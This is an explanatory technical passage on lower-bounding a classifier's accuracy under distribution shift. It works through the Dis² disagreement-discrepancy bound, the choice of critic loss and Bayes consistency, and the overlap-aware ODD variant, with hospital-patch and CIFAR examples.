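The contribution of a source patch therefore lies in an interval of width $2/n_S$, while that of a target patch lies in an interval of width $1/n_T$. Hoeffding's inequality applies to sums of independent quantities that each lie in a known interval. It limits the probability that the expected sum exceeds the observed sum by $t$ or more to

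$$\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the width of the $i$-th interval. Here the squared widths add up to

$$n_S\left(\frac{2}{n_S}\right)^2 + n_T\left(\frac{1}{n_T}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{n_S}+\frac{1}{n_T}.$$

The 4 comes from squaring the 2 in the width for source patches. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for $t$ gives the sampling term.

Because of the factor of 4, a shortage of source patches increases the term more than an equal shortage of target patches. At δ = 1%, the term is 5.7 points with 10,000 source patches and 1,000 target patches, but 9.7 points with the numbers reversed. This is inconvenient because only the source patches need labels.

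The Dis² term does not depend on the number of features. With 10,000 patches from each side and δ = 1%, it is 3.4 points for any class of critics. The corresponding term in the HΔH-bound was 32 points even for straight lines in a plane. The Dis² term is smaller because it concerns only one classifier and one critic, both fixed by training before the measurement.

Searching a large class is still difficult, however. Rosenfeld and Garg note that if the best linear critic satisfies the assumption, the trained critic satisfies it only to within two error terms. One shrinks as the samples grow, and the other depends on how closely the surrogate follows the true number of disagreements. Their bound includes neither term, so the assumption about the trained critic has to cover both.

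### The procedure

A hospital that wants to compute the bound can proceed as follows.

1. **Split the data.** Set aside labelled source patches and unlabelled target patches that played no part in training the classifier. Keep these for measurement, and use other patches from both sides to train critics.
2. **Train several critics.** Freeze the classifier and compute its features or logits for every patch. Train linear critics from different starting points and with different settings. On source patches, reward each critic for agreeing with the classifier's prediction, and on target patches, for disagreeing with it.
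3. **Select one.** Compute every critic's discrepancy on the held-out patches and keep the critic with the largest.
4. **Measure the rates.** On the held-out patches, record the classifier's source error and the selected critic's disagreement with the classifier on source and on target.
5. **Add the terms.** Add the source error, the target disagreement and the sampling term, and subtract the source disagreement. One minus the result is the lower bound on accuracy.

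Step 2 uses the classifier's own predictions instead of true labels, which are needed only for the source error in step 4. Training a critic takes little compute compared with training a network, since only one layer changes. Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each dataset and kept the one with the largest discrepancy.

The held-out patches are necessary because critics overfit. With the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg recommend, the average discrepancy was 83% on the critics' training samples but 33% on held-out samples. Using the training figure would make the bound nearly useless, though not too optimistic. With a source error of 8%, the lower bound on accuracy would be at most 9%.

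The same held-out patches can be used both to select a critic and to measure its discrepancy, provided the assumption holds for at least one of the 30 critics. The theorem applies to that critic because its training ended before anyone looked at the held-out patches. The selected critic has a measured discrepancy at least as large, so its accuracy bound is the same or lower and is also valid. The largest of 30 measured discrepancies does tend to be too high, but this error only lowers the accuracy bound. The same reasoning does not justify computing several bounds, for instance one on features and one on logits, and reporting whichever gives the highest accuracy.

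### A worked example

Suppose the classifier mislabels 8% of 10,000 held-out source patches. The selected critic disagrees with it on 4% of these patches and on 30% of the target patches, so the discrepancy is 26 percentage points. The table gives the bound at δ = 1% for two sizes of target sample, assuming the same measured rates in both. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | 10,000 target patches | 68 target patches |
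|---|---|---|
| Source error | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Critic's disagreement on the target | +30.0 | +30.0 |
| Critic's disagreement on the source | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Sampling term | +3.4 | +18.7 |
| Upper bound on error | 37.4 | 52.7 |
| Lower bound on accuracy | 62.6 | 47.3 |

The smaller sample lowers the bound by 15 points, although the classifier and the critic behave identically. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's target samples are this small, and they explain that the sampling term then dominates and makes the bound much too low. A hospital can often avoid this because unlabelled patches cost little. With 500 target patches the term falls to 7.4 points, but it cannot fall below 3.0 points unless the source sample also grows.

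Requiring more certainty lowers the bound only slightly when the samples are large. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by 0.8 points with 10,000 target patches and by 4.2 points with 68.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the width of each interval, not the fact that most source patches contribute nothing, so the sampling term is larger than it needs to be. A normal approximation to the same sum would give about 1.3 points instead of 3.4 for the large sample, and about 13 instead of 18.7 for the small one. The approximation is less safe because its stated probability is only approximate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size.

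A poor search for critics does more damage than a loose sampling term, and it raises the bound instead of lowering it. Suppose another linear critic disagrees with the classifier on 38% of the target patches and still only 4% of the source patches. With 10,000 patches from each side, finding this critic would lower the bound from 62.6% to 54.6%. If the true accuracy is 60%, the lower bound is valid, but a hospital that missed the critic would report the higher one, which is not. Marchant and colleagues stress that underestimating the largest discrepancy gives a tighter bound, which looks like a better result but may be invalid.

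### What "almost provable" means

Rosenfeld and Garg call their bounds "(almost) provable". They prove the step from the trained critic's measured rates to a bound on target error, including the allowance for an unlucky sample, but they assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's.

That assumption contains all the information about the shift. Since $\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$ always holds, $\Delta(h,y^*) \leq \Delta(h,h')$ is true exactly when $\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,h')$. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the bound without its sampling term. Rosenfeld and Garg point this out and use it to check the assumption on benchmarks that have target labels.

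If the measured rates in the worked example are exact, source accuracy is 92% and the assumption is that accuracy falls by at most 26 points, to no less than 66%. The assumption holds if the true accuracy after the shift is 70%. At 60%, the assumption is false and the bound of 62.6% is invalid. At 64%, the assumption is also false, but the bound is still valid because the sampling term lowers it below 66%. With larger samples, the bound would rise towards 66% and become invalid once it passed 64%.

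A valid bound is therefore weak evidence for the assumption when the samples are small. With 68 target patches, the bound of 47.3% would be valid in all three cases. The sampling term accounted for much of the logit version's coverage in Rosenfeld and Garg's main comparison, where leaving it out reduced coverage from 99% to 76%. Some of the additional failures may come from ordinary sampling error, so the drop doesn't show how often the assumption was false.

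Rosenfeld and Garg also assume that the same labelling rule applies to source and target. Mishra and Liu derive a more general bound without this assumption, which adds λ to the right-hand side and replaces the true rule with the classifier that has the lowest combined error. Suppose the new hospital receives the same mix of patches as the old ones, but its pathologists count small clusters of tumour cells that the others ignored. This changes the correct label of 10% of patches, all of which the classifier had classified correctly under the old rule, so its accuracy falls from 92% to 82%.

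The source and target patches are the same, so any critic now disagrees with the classifier equally often on both, and every discrepancy is zero. With 10,000 patches from each side, the Dis² bound is about 88.6%, which is invalid. Every classifier mislabels each relabelled patch at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%, and the version of the bound that includes λ is at most 78.6%. But calculating λ requires target labels, so Mishra and Liu return to a single labelling rule, under which they set λ to zero.

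The Dis² assumption is equivalent to its bound, but the same could be said of other methods. An ATC estimate, for example, is valid exactly when there are no more mistakes above its confidence threshold than correct predictions below it, which could also be called an assumption. The advantage of the Dis² assumption is that users can judge whether it is likely to hold without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg expected it to fail more often after domain-adversarial training, because such training makes source and target features look alike, which limits how much any critic's disagreement can differ between them. Coverage on the logits was indeed lower for classifiers trained that way, at 75%.

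## Training the second classifier

The critic's training matters because a hospital that misses the better critic reports a higher bound, which may be false, as the earlier example of two critics showed. When ordinary training goes badly, the developer sees a low test accuracy, but without target labels the hospital can discover that a critic is badly trained only by finding a better one.

### The training objective

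One can't train a critic directly on the number of disagreements. A tiny change in the critic's weights usually changes none of its predictions, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Training therefore minimises a smooth surrogate loss instead.

Write $p_c$ for the critic's softmax probability for class $c$, and $p_h$ for its probability for the class that the classifier in use, $h$, predicts. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is $-\log p_h$. It is zero when the critic is certain of the same class as $h$ and grows without limit as $p_h$ approaches zero. The objective is the average cross-entropy on source samples plus the average of a disagreement loss $\ell_{\text{dis}}$ on target samples:

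$$\frac{1}{m_S}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{source}} -\log p_h(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{m_T}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{target}} \ell_{\text{dis}}(x),$$

where $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the numbers of training samples. Averaging the two sets separately gives them equal weight even if one is much larger. Researchers agree on cross-entropy for the source but have proposed several disagreement losses for the target.

### Four disagreement losses

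Let $z_h$ be the critic's logit for the class that $h$ predicts, and let $\bar z$ be the average of the critic's other $k-1$ logits. The four losses are as follows.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | $\log p_h$ |
| Averaged cross-entropy | $-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c\neq h}\log p_c$ |
| Logistic loss | $\log\left(1+e^{z_h-\bar z}\right)$ |
| Complement loss | $-\log(1-p_h)$ |

Chuang and colleagues used negative cross-entropy to train their check models. Averaged cross-entropy comes from Ginsberg and colleagues, who train critics to test whether a shift is harmful. Rosenfeld and Garg devised the logistic loss for Dis². Marchant and colleagues present the complement loss as new, but it is the same as a loss that Rosenfeld and Garg attribute to Pagliardini and colleagues, who train groups of networks to disagree on unfamiliar data. In that version the formula is

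$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_{c\neq h}e^{z_c}}\right).$$

The fraction equals $p_h/(1-p_h)$, so the whole expression is $\log\frac{1}{1-p_h}$, or $-\log(1-p_h)$.

With two classes, the last three losses in the table are identical, so the choice between them makes no difference to the tumour classifier. They differ when there are more classes, and the next table gives their values with ten classes for four possible outputs of a critic on one target photograph. Lower values are better, and an ideal loss would be lower in both of the last two rows than in either of the first two.

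| Critic's probabilities | Critic and $h$ | Negative cross-entropy | Averaged cross-entropy | Logistic | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% for $h$'s class, 0.1% for each other | Agree | −0.01 | 6.80 | 6.79 | 4.61 |
| 12% for $h$'s class, 9.8% for each other | Agree | −2.12 | 2.33 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 30% for $h$'s class, 62% for one other, 1% for each of the rest | Disagree | −1.20 | 4.15 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
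| 1% for $h$'s class, 11% for each other | Disagree | −4.61 | 2.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

No loss passes this test, because all four are higher in the third row than in the second.

Another fault of negative cross-entropy is that it has no lower limit. Suppose a critic agrees with $h$ on 99 of 100 target photographs, giving $h$'s class a probability of $p_h = 0.99$ on each, and on the last one has $p_h = e^{-100}$. Its average loss is −1.01. A critic that disagrees on all 100, with $p_h = 0.4$ on each, has an average loss of −0.92. The first critic has the lower loss although it disagrees only once. The loss is also nearly flat where the critic agrees confidently, so training hardly changes the predictions that most need to change. Rosenfeld and Garg found that negative cross-entropy gave much smaller discrepancies than the logistic or complement loss.

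They prefer the logistic loss for two reasons. First, it is convex in the logits (its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points), which makes it easier to minimise. Second, once divided by $\log 2$, it is never below the count of agreements. When the critic agrees with $h$, $z_h is at least as large as every other logit, and so at least as large as their average, which makes the loss before the division at least $\log 2$. A low average loss therefore guarantees a low rate of agreement.

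The complement loss has neither property. In the second row of the table, the critic agrees with $h$, but the complement loss divided by $\log 2$ is only 0.18. The loss also isn't convex. With three classes, a logit of 0 for $h$'s class and logits of $t$ and $-t$ for the others, it is 0.12 at $t=-2$ and $t=2$ but 0.41 at their midpoint, $t=0$.

The same example shows a weakness of the logistic loss. The average of $t$ and $-t$ is zero, so the logistic loss is 0.69 for every $t$. At $t=2$ the critic gives another class a clearly higher logit than $h$'s class, yet the loss is no lower than when all three logits are equal. A critic disagrees with $h$ when any one other class has the highest logit, but the logistic loss depends on the average logit of all the other classes.

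### Bayes consistency

In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues showed that the logistic loss can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and a critic that can be any function. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, under these conditions, every critic that minimises it also maximises the true discrepancy, whatever the source and target distributions.

With no restriction on the critic, one can choose its output separately for each kind of input. Suppose some kind of photograph makes up 8% of the source and 10% of the target. Disagreeing with $h$ on all of them adds 10 points to the target disagreement and 8 points to the source disagreement, so the discrepancy rises by 2 points. If the figures were reversed, it would fall by 2 points. The best critic therefore disagrees with $h$ wherever the ratio of source density to target density,

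$$r = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)},$$

is below 1, and agrees wherever it is above 1. The proof compares this rule with the output that minimises the surrogate at each value of $r$.

### The ten-class case

For photographs with density ratio $r$, the objective per unit of target density is $r$ times the cross-entropy plus the logistic loss. The logistic loss depends only on the average of the other nine logits, and for a given average the cross-entropy is lowest when they are all equal. Let $u$ be the amount by which $z_h$ exceeds them. The critic agrees with $h$ if $u$ is positive and disagrees if it is negative. The objective and its slope are

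$$J(u) = r\log\left(1+9e^{-u}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{u}\right),$$

$$J'(u) = -\frac{9r}{e^{u}+9}+\frac{e^{u}}{1+e^{u}}.$$

At equal logits, $u=0$ and the slope is

$$J'(0) = -\frac{9}{10}\,r+\frac{1}{2},$$

which is zero when $r = 10/18$, or about 0.56. If $r$ is larger than this, the slope at zero is negative. Since $J$ is convex, its minimum then lies at a positive $u$, where the critic agrees with $h$. For every ratio between 10/18 and 1, disagreeing would raise the true discrepancy, but the critic that minimises the surrogate agrees.

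In the example, $r$ is 0.8 and the slope at zero is −0.22. At the minimum, $h$'s class has a probability of 17.7% and each of the others has 9.1%, so the critic agrees with $h$ and the 2 points of discrepancy are lost. The lost discrepancy can be much larger. If half the target photographs and 30% of the source photographs are of one kind, the ratio is 0.6 and 20 points are lost.

The two terms of $J'(0)$ show where the error comes from. At the point where the critic's prediction switches, each source photograph contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9 towards agreement, and each target photograph contributes one of magnitude 0.5 towards disagreement. One source photograph therefore counts as much as 1.8 target photographs, although they should count equally.

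With $k$ classes, the switch comes at $r = k/(2k-2)$. This is the correct value, 1, for two classes, but 0.75 for three and close to 0.5 for a hundred. Averaged cross-entropy is worse, with a switch at $1/(k-1)$, or 1/9 for ten classes. Both losses can go wrong only on kinds of input that occur in both source and target, because the ratio is zero or infinite elsewhere. Marchant and colleagues suggest that this problem may explain the unstable training that led Mishra and Liu to develop ODD.

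The value of 10/18 also depends on how the two terms are weighted. Rosenfeld and Garg first divided the cross-entropy by $\log k$ and the logistic loss by $\log 2$, then dropped both factors because dropping them often gave a larger discrepancy. If the factors were kept, the switch for ten classes would come at 1.85, and the critic would disagree even on some photographs that are more common in the source. Without them, multiplying the logistic loss by 1.8 would put the switch at exactly 1. The fault therefore lies partly in the weighting, which is easy to change.

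### Whether the complement loss is consistent

Marchant and colleagues also state a theorem that the complement loss, paired with cross-entropy, is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. The argument works for two classes but has a gap for three or more.

At density ratio $r$, the objective is $-r\log p_h-\log(1-p_h)$, which is lowest when $p_h = r/(1+r)$. For $r = 0.8$ this is 44.4%, which leaves 55.6% for the other classes. With two classes, the other class gets all of it and the critic disagrees with $h$, as it should. With ten classes, the objective has the same value however the 55.6% is divided among the other nine. The critic disagrees with $h$ if one of them gets 50%, but agrees if they share it equally, because each then gets only 6.2% and $h$'s class is the most probable. Both critics minimise the surrogate, but only the one that disagrees maximises the discrepancy, so the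 surrogate does not meet the definition of consistency. The same construction works for every ratio between 1/9 and 1.

The gap is in the case of critics that agree with $h$ when they should disagree. The proof covers only those with $p_h$ above 50%, but with ten classes a critic can agree with $h$ when $p_h$ is barely above 10%.

The complement loss may still be the better choice. Where $r$ is between 10/18 and 1, the only minimiser of the logistic objective agrees with $h$, whereas the complement objective has some minimisers that agree and some that disagree. Training may also favour those that disagree, because the complement loss raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the most probable alternative rises most. The logistic loss raises them all equally.

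Consistency is a weak guide to how well a loss works in Dis². Negative cross-entropy switches at the right ratio, 1, but had the worst results in tests. The critics in Dis² are linear, so their output can't be set separately for each kind of input, and they are trained on finite samples. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that theory for restricted classes of model doesn't yet extend to deep networks. Experiments are needed to determine which loss finds the larger discrepancy in practice.

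### Testing the losses on real shifts

Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original code and 11 datasets, using linear critics on the logits. They trained critics with the logistic loss and with the complement loss for 130 combinations of shift and model. The complement loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size, gave $p = 1.8\times10^{-11}$. The test assumes that the 130 results are independent, but many share a dataset, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The comparison shows which of the two critics was better, but not how close either came to the largest discrepancy a linear critic could reach, because nobody can compute that maximum.

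An earlier comparison by Rosenfeld and Garg had the opposite result. They tested the logistic loss against the same complement formula, with identical settings and random seeds, and the logistic loss had a higher average discrepancy on held-out samples ($p = 0.009$ in a paired t-test). The averages were fairly close, though, and the complement loss did very well on a subset of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg don't specify whether the critics used features or logits, so a difference in inputs may explain the disagreement. Neither result shows that one loss is best for every shift.

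A larger discrepancy lowers the bound on accuracy. Another of Marchant and colleagues' experiments mainly tested deliberately altered target data but included unaltered data as a baseline. On the unaltered data, the complement loss gave the largest discrepancy of three losses in 87.5% of cases. The resulting lower bounds on accuracy for five shifts, in per cent, show the size of the effect:

| Shift | True accuracy | Averaged cross-entropy | Logistic | Complement |
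|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 90.7 | 85.1 | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 83.1 | 83.1 | 73.5 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pixelation | 68.0 | 71.9 | 52.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 91.2 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100, contrast | 67.0 | 51.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

They computed each bound only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from any single shift, but the direction is the same in every row. With averaged cross-entropy, the bound for pixelated photographs is 3.9 points above the true accuracy. The logistic bounds are all valid, so in these five cases the complement loss had none to correct and only made them looser. The complement-loss bounds are on average 40 points below the true accuracy, compared with 21 for the logistic loss, and the one for CIFAR-100 is vacuous.

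The logistic loss gave tighter bounds than the complement loss because training with it missed critics that the complement loss found. Each complement-loss bound comes from a linear critic whose disagreements were counted on held-out photographs, so the complement loss is not too pessimistic. A logistic bound is still defensible, because Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption is about the critic that training finds, but the assumption is harder to satisfy when that critic is weaker.

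In the replication, the complement loss did prevent some failures on classifiers produced by domain-adversarial training. The bound failed on these 13 times with the logistic loss and 6 times with the complement loss. If the 130 combinations were divided equally among the five training methods, 52 were domain-adversarial, and the failure rate fell from 25% to 12%. The 25% failure rate is consistent with the 75% coverage that Rosenfeld and Garg reported. Some improvement was to be expected, because lowering a bound makes it valid at least as often.

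With both losses, the bounds failed more often than the stated probability δ when δ was small, although the failure rate with the complement loss was closer to δ at most values. Rosenfeld and Garg found no such excess, but they left domain-adversarial classifiers out of that check, which may explain the difference. Six failures out of 130 is 4.6%, well above a δ of 1%.

### Inputs, restarts and selection

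A hospital must also choose whether to give the critic features or logits. Rosenfeld and Garg recommend logits because a trained network's features tend to vary along few directions, often not many more than there are classes, so the logits should keep most of what distinguishes source from target. Switching from features to logits raises the bound but requires a stronger assumption. Keeping only some of the features' main directions of variation has the same effect.

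The larger class of critics lowers the accuracy bound only if training finds a critic with a larger held-out discrepancy. With ten classes, a linear critic on 2,048 features has 20,490 parameters. Trained on only a few dozen target photographs, it can easily learn to disagree with the classifier on all of them without learning anything that carries over to others. Its held-out discrepancy may then be small and the bound too high. Training on more target photographs reduces this risk and so tends to lower the bound.

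Restarts can lower the bound but never raise it, provided one keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy. In the experiment with altered data, Marchant and colleagues trained 30 critics from random starting points, each for 100 passes over the data. How much restarts help should depend on the loss. With the logistic loss, the objective for a linear critic is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Different starts then matter mainly because training stops before reaching the minimum. The complement loss isn't convex, so different starts may lead to quite different critics.

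Selection should use the held-out discrepancy rather than the training loss. The training loss is only a surrogate, and the critic with the lowest loss of the 30 may not have the most useful disagreements. Counting disagreements on held-out samples partly makes up for a poor surrogate and gives a bound no higher than selection by training loss would.

The same rule removes the need to decide which loss is best. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with both the logistic and the complement loss, choosing between them on one half of the held-out data and measuring the chosen critic on the other half. Splitting the data removes the slight upward bias in the largest of several measured discrepancies, but a valid bound doesn't require it, and it can loosen the bound more than the bias does. With 10,000 held-out samples each from source and target and δ = 1%, halving them raises the sampling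 term from 3.4 to 4.8 points. In the earlier worked example, where the critic disagrees on 30% of target patches and 4% of source patches, taking the largest measured discrepancy among 30 equally good critics would inflate it by only about 1 point, even if their measurement errors were independent.

A hospital can also try different weights on the two terms of the objective. If trying more losses, weights and restarts no longer raises the held-out discrepancy, the best linear critic is probably not much better than the one already found, though no test on unlabelled data can confirm this.

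## Discounting the region where source and target overlap

Better losses, more restarts and held-out selection are all meant to find a critic with a larger discrepancy, so they tend to lower the bound on accuracy. Mishra and Liu think the Dis² critic already makes the bound lower than necessary. Their method, ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), discourages the critic from disagreeing with the classifier on target inputs that resemble source inputs. Its bounds are usually higher than those of Dis² and closer to the true accuracy, but more of them are invalid.

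### Agreeing and disagreeing on the same patches

The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on source patches and disagree with it on target patches, which conflict when some patches look the same at both hospitals. Suppose pale patches make up 10% of the source and 10% of the target. If the critic switches from agreeing to disagreeing with the classifier on all of them, both disagreement rates rise by 10 percentage points, so its discrepancy doesn't change. Mishra and Liu argue that training is unstable in this region because agreement and disagreement can give the same discrepancy, and that the critic ends up disagreeing more than necessary.

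But disagreement that cancels in this way doesn't lower the bound. The critic lowers it only by disagreeing on patches that are more common in the target. If a kind of patch makes up 8% of the source and 10% of the target, disagreeing on all patches of that kind lowers the bound by 2 points. Dis² subtracts those 2 points because the classifier might be wrong on such patches. Mishra and Liu consider this unlikely. The classifier learned from many labelled patches of the same kind, so they expect it to do about as well on them at the new hospital.

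### The overlap set and the added assumption

They define the overlap as the inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions:

$$D_\alpha = \{x : p_S(x) > \alpha \ \text{and}\ p_T(x) > \alpha\}.$$

For two bell curves with means −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of α = 0.02 gives an overlap from −1.29 to 1.29, which contains 18% of each distribution. The densities can still differ a lot inside the overlap. The source is about seven times as dense as the target at one end, and the reverse is true at the other.

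The discrepancy then splits into two parts,

$$\Delta(h,h') = \Delta_{\text{in}}(h,h') + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,h').$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is the share of all target inputs that lie in the overlap and on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree, minus the same share for the source. $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is the corresponding difference outside the overlap. ODD makes one assumption about each part:

$$\Delta_{\text{in}}(h,y^*) \leq 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,y^*) \leq \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,h').$$

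The inequality for the overlap is new. It requires that the classifier's mistakes there make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The other inequality is the Dis² assumption, restricted to inputs outside the overlap. If both hold and one labelling rule applies everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta_{\text{out}}(h,h') + \text{sampling term}.$$

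The sampling term is the same as in Dis². Mishra and Liu state the overlap assumption for the true rule, but their printed proof applies it to the critic. This is easy to repair by adding the two inequalities, which gives $\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,h')$. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as before, provided the overlap set is fixed before the measurement.

The threshold α controls how much the user assumes. If α is so high that no input counts as overlap, ODD is the same as Dis². If α is zero and both distributions cover the same inputs, every input lies in the overlap, and the user assumes that accuracy does not fall at all. Mishra and Liu would ideally choose the smallest α for which the overlap assumption holds on held-out data, but checking that directly requires target labels.

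### When the target has more of the hard patches

Familiarity with a kind of patch is a good reason to expect the same error rate on it at both hospitals. But the overlap assumption concerns the total share of mistakes, which also depends on how common each kind is. Suppose there are only two kinds of patch:

| | Share of source | Share of target | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 50% | 2% |
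| Blurred | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Both kinds of patch are common at both hospitals, so a suitable α puts all patches in the overlap. The classifier does exactly as well on each kind as before, but its error is 4.8% on the source and 16% on the target, so the assumption is false. Nothing lies outside the overlap, so $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is zero for every critic. With 10,000 patches from each hospital and δ = 1%, the theorem's lower bound on accuracy is 91.8%, but the true accuracy is 84%. A Dis² critic that disagrees with the classifier on all the blurred patches has a discrepancy of 40 points, which gives a valid but very loose bound of 51.8%.

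The covariate-shift formula applies here because the labelling rule is the same in source and target and the source contains labelled patches of both kinds, so the user doesn't have to assume anything about the relative difficulty of the overlap. The formula gives each sharp source patch a weight of 5/9 and each blurred one a weight of 5, and the weighted error is exactly 16%. In practice these weights are hard to estimate. EPA, the reweighting method of Amoukou and colleagues, avoids estimating the full density ratio by matching only chosen statistics. Even a rough reweighted estimate could show a user that the hard part of the overlap is more common in the target than in the source.

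### The domain classifier and the weighted loss

Densities are hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs, so Mishra and Liu instead train a small network, called a domain classifier, to tell source samples from target samples.

1. Train the domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target samples, using the same features or logits that the critic will receive.
2. For each target sample, record $s(x)$, the probability that the domain classifier gives to "target". It is low for samples that look like source samples.
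3. Start the critic as a copy of the classifier in use and train it to minimise the loss below.
4. Train 30 critics in this way, keep the one with the largest discrepancy, and compute the bound.

$$\frac{1}{m_S}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{source}} -\log p_h(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{m_T}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{target}} s(x)\,\ell_{\text{dis}}(x)$$

The only change from Dis² is the weight $s(x)$. Source samples in the overlap keep their full weight, so the critic still learns to agree on them. When Mishra and Liu discounted these samples too, the MAE rose only from 12.2 to 12.4 points.

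We can calculate the effect of the weights for a critic whose output can be set separately for each kind of input. With $r$ again the ratio of source density to target density, an ideal domain classifier gives $s(x) = 1/(1+r)$. If the unweighted critic switches from disagreement to agreement at $r = t$, the weighted one switches where $r(1+r) = t$. For two classes, the switch moves from $r = 1$ to $r = 0.62$. For ten classes and the logistic loss, it moves from 0.56 to 0.40 with the loss as written above, and from 1.85 to 0.95 with the scaling factors 1/log 10 and 1/log 2 that Mishra and Liu include in their formulas.

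The patches that make up 8% of the source and 10% of the target have a source-to-target ratio of 0.8. A two-class Dis² critic disagrees with the classifier on them, which adds 2 points to the discrepancy. An ODD critic agrees with the classifier on them, so it doesn't add those points. If the patches made up only 5% of the source, the ratio would be 0.5 and both critics would disagree with the classifier.

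Mishra and Liu also describe a hard-weight version that ignores every target sample the domain classifier classifies as source. With an ideal domain classifier, this version would not move the two-class switch, because it ignores only samples with a ratio above 1, where the critic agrees anyway.

In some cases, the weighted loss therefore discounts less of the overlap than the theorem does. The blurred patches have a ratio of 0.2, so the critic still disagrees with the classifier on them, and its discrepancy over all patches is 40 points, as with Dis². If blurred patches instead made up 40% of the source and 60% of the target, their ratio would be 0.67 and the ODD critic would agree with the classifier everywhere. The bound would then be 83.4%, above the true accuracy of 81.2%, while Dis² would give 63.4%.

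A poor domain classifier can also make the bound too high. If it can't separate source from target even where they differ, it gives all target samples a weight near one half, so the critic is trained less strongly to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that their weights may not measure overlap well. They tried seven domain classifier designs, from a linear classifier to a four-layer network, with average accuracies between 66% and 71%. The MAE of the resulting bounds varied only from 12.2 to 12.8 points. They don't give the coverage for each design.

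### The synthetic datasets

Mishra and Liu first compared the methods on 4,000 generated datasets. In each, the source and target are two-dimensional bell-shaped clouds of points, and an irregular curve divides the points into two classes. They drew 100 values for the degree of overlap, repeated this 40 times, and averaged the results in 20 bins. The classifier, the critic and the domain classifier were all small neural networks.

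As the overlap grew, the Dis² critics began to disagree with the classifier on source points and still disagreed with it on many target points. The ODD critics kept agreeing with the classifier on source points and agreed with it much more on target points. The ODD bound was therefore closer to the true accuracy, especially when the overlap was large.

The classifier's own error inside the overlap also made up nearly the same share of source and target, and Mishra and Liu cite this as support for their assumption. But the assumption requires the difference between the two shares to be zero or negative, and an average close to zero could include many datasets where it is slightly positive. Unlike the example with blurred patches, the generator also did not deliberately place more target points in the hard part of the overlap.

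For both kinds of critic, the discrepancy outside the overlap differed from the whole discrepancy by less than 0.01%. Mishra and Liu conclude that ODD improves the bound by selecting a different critic, not by leaving out part of a given critic's disagreement. Such a small difference also means that the Dis² critics had the larger average discrepancy outside the overlap, which ODD is supposed to maximise. A user who trained both critics and kept the one with the larger $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ would often end up with the Dis² bound.

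### Results on real shifts

For real data, Mishra and Liu used linear critics, δ = 1%, and the image datasets and training methods of Rosenfeld and Garg. The table gives their results for classifiers without domain-adversarial training, with MAE and overestimation in percentage points.

| Critic's input | Method | MAE | Coverage | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Dis² | 28.4 | 100% | none |
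| Features | ODD | 25.4 | 98.9% | 3.1 |
| Logits | Dis² | 15.3 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| Logits | ODD | 11.9 | 93.4% | 2.9 |
| Logits, no sampling term | Dis² | 10.0 | 68.1% | 7.8 |
| Logits, no sampling term | ODD | 9.4 | 49.5% | 8.0 |

On logits, ODD reduces the MAE by 3.4 points but raises the share of invalid bounds from 1.1% to 6.6%. Much of ODD's coverage comes from the sampling term, which allows for finite samples. Without it, half of the ODD bounds are invalid.

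All the coverage figures are consistent with a total of 91 predictions, of which, on logits, 90 were valid for Dis² and 85 for ODD. But in the text of their June 2025 preprint, Mishra and Liu count 94 predictions, 89 of them valid for both methods, which is inconsistent with the table. They also write that both methods were always valid on features, but the table shows one invalid ODD bound.

They also group the predictions by which methods' bounds were valid. At least one method's bound was valid for every prediction, so the case counts below can be calculated from the coverage figures.

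| Logits, no domain-adversarial training | Cases | Average error of Dis² | Average error of ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valid | 84 | 16.1 too low | 12.3 too low |
| Only Dis² valid | 6 | 5.4 too low | 2.5 too high |
| Only ODD valid | 1 | 1.7 too high | 0.3 too low |

The 2.5 points in the middle row and the overestimation of 2.9 points in the previous table should be the same number, so the ODD figures probably come from slightly different runs. Either way, the invalid bounds were only a few points too high on average. Using the main table's figures, ODD has the lower average penalty unless overestimating by a point is more than about 20 times as harmful as underestimating by a point.

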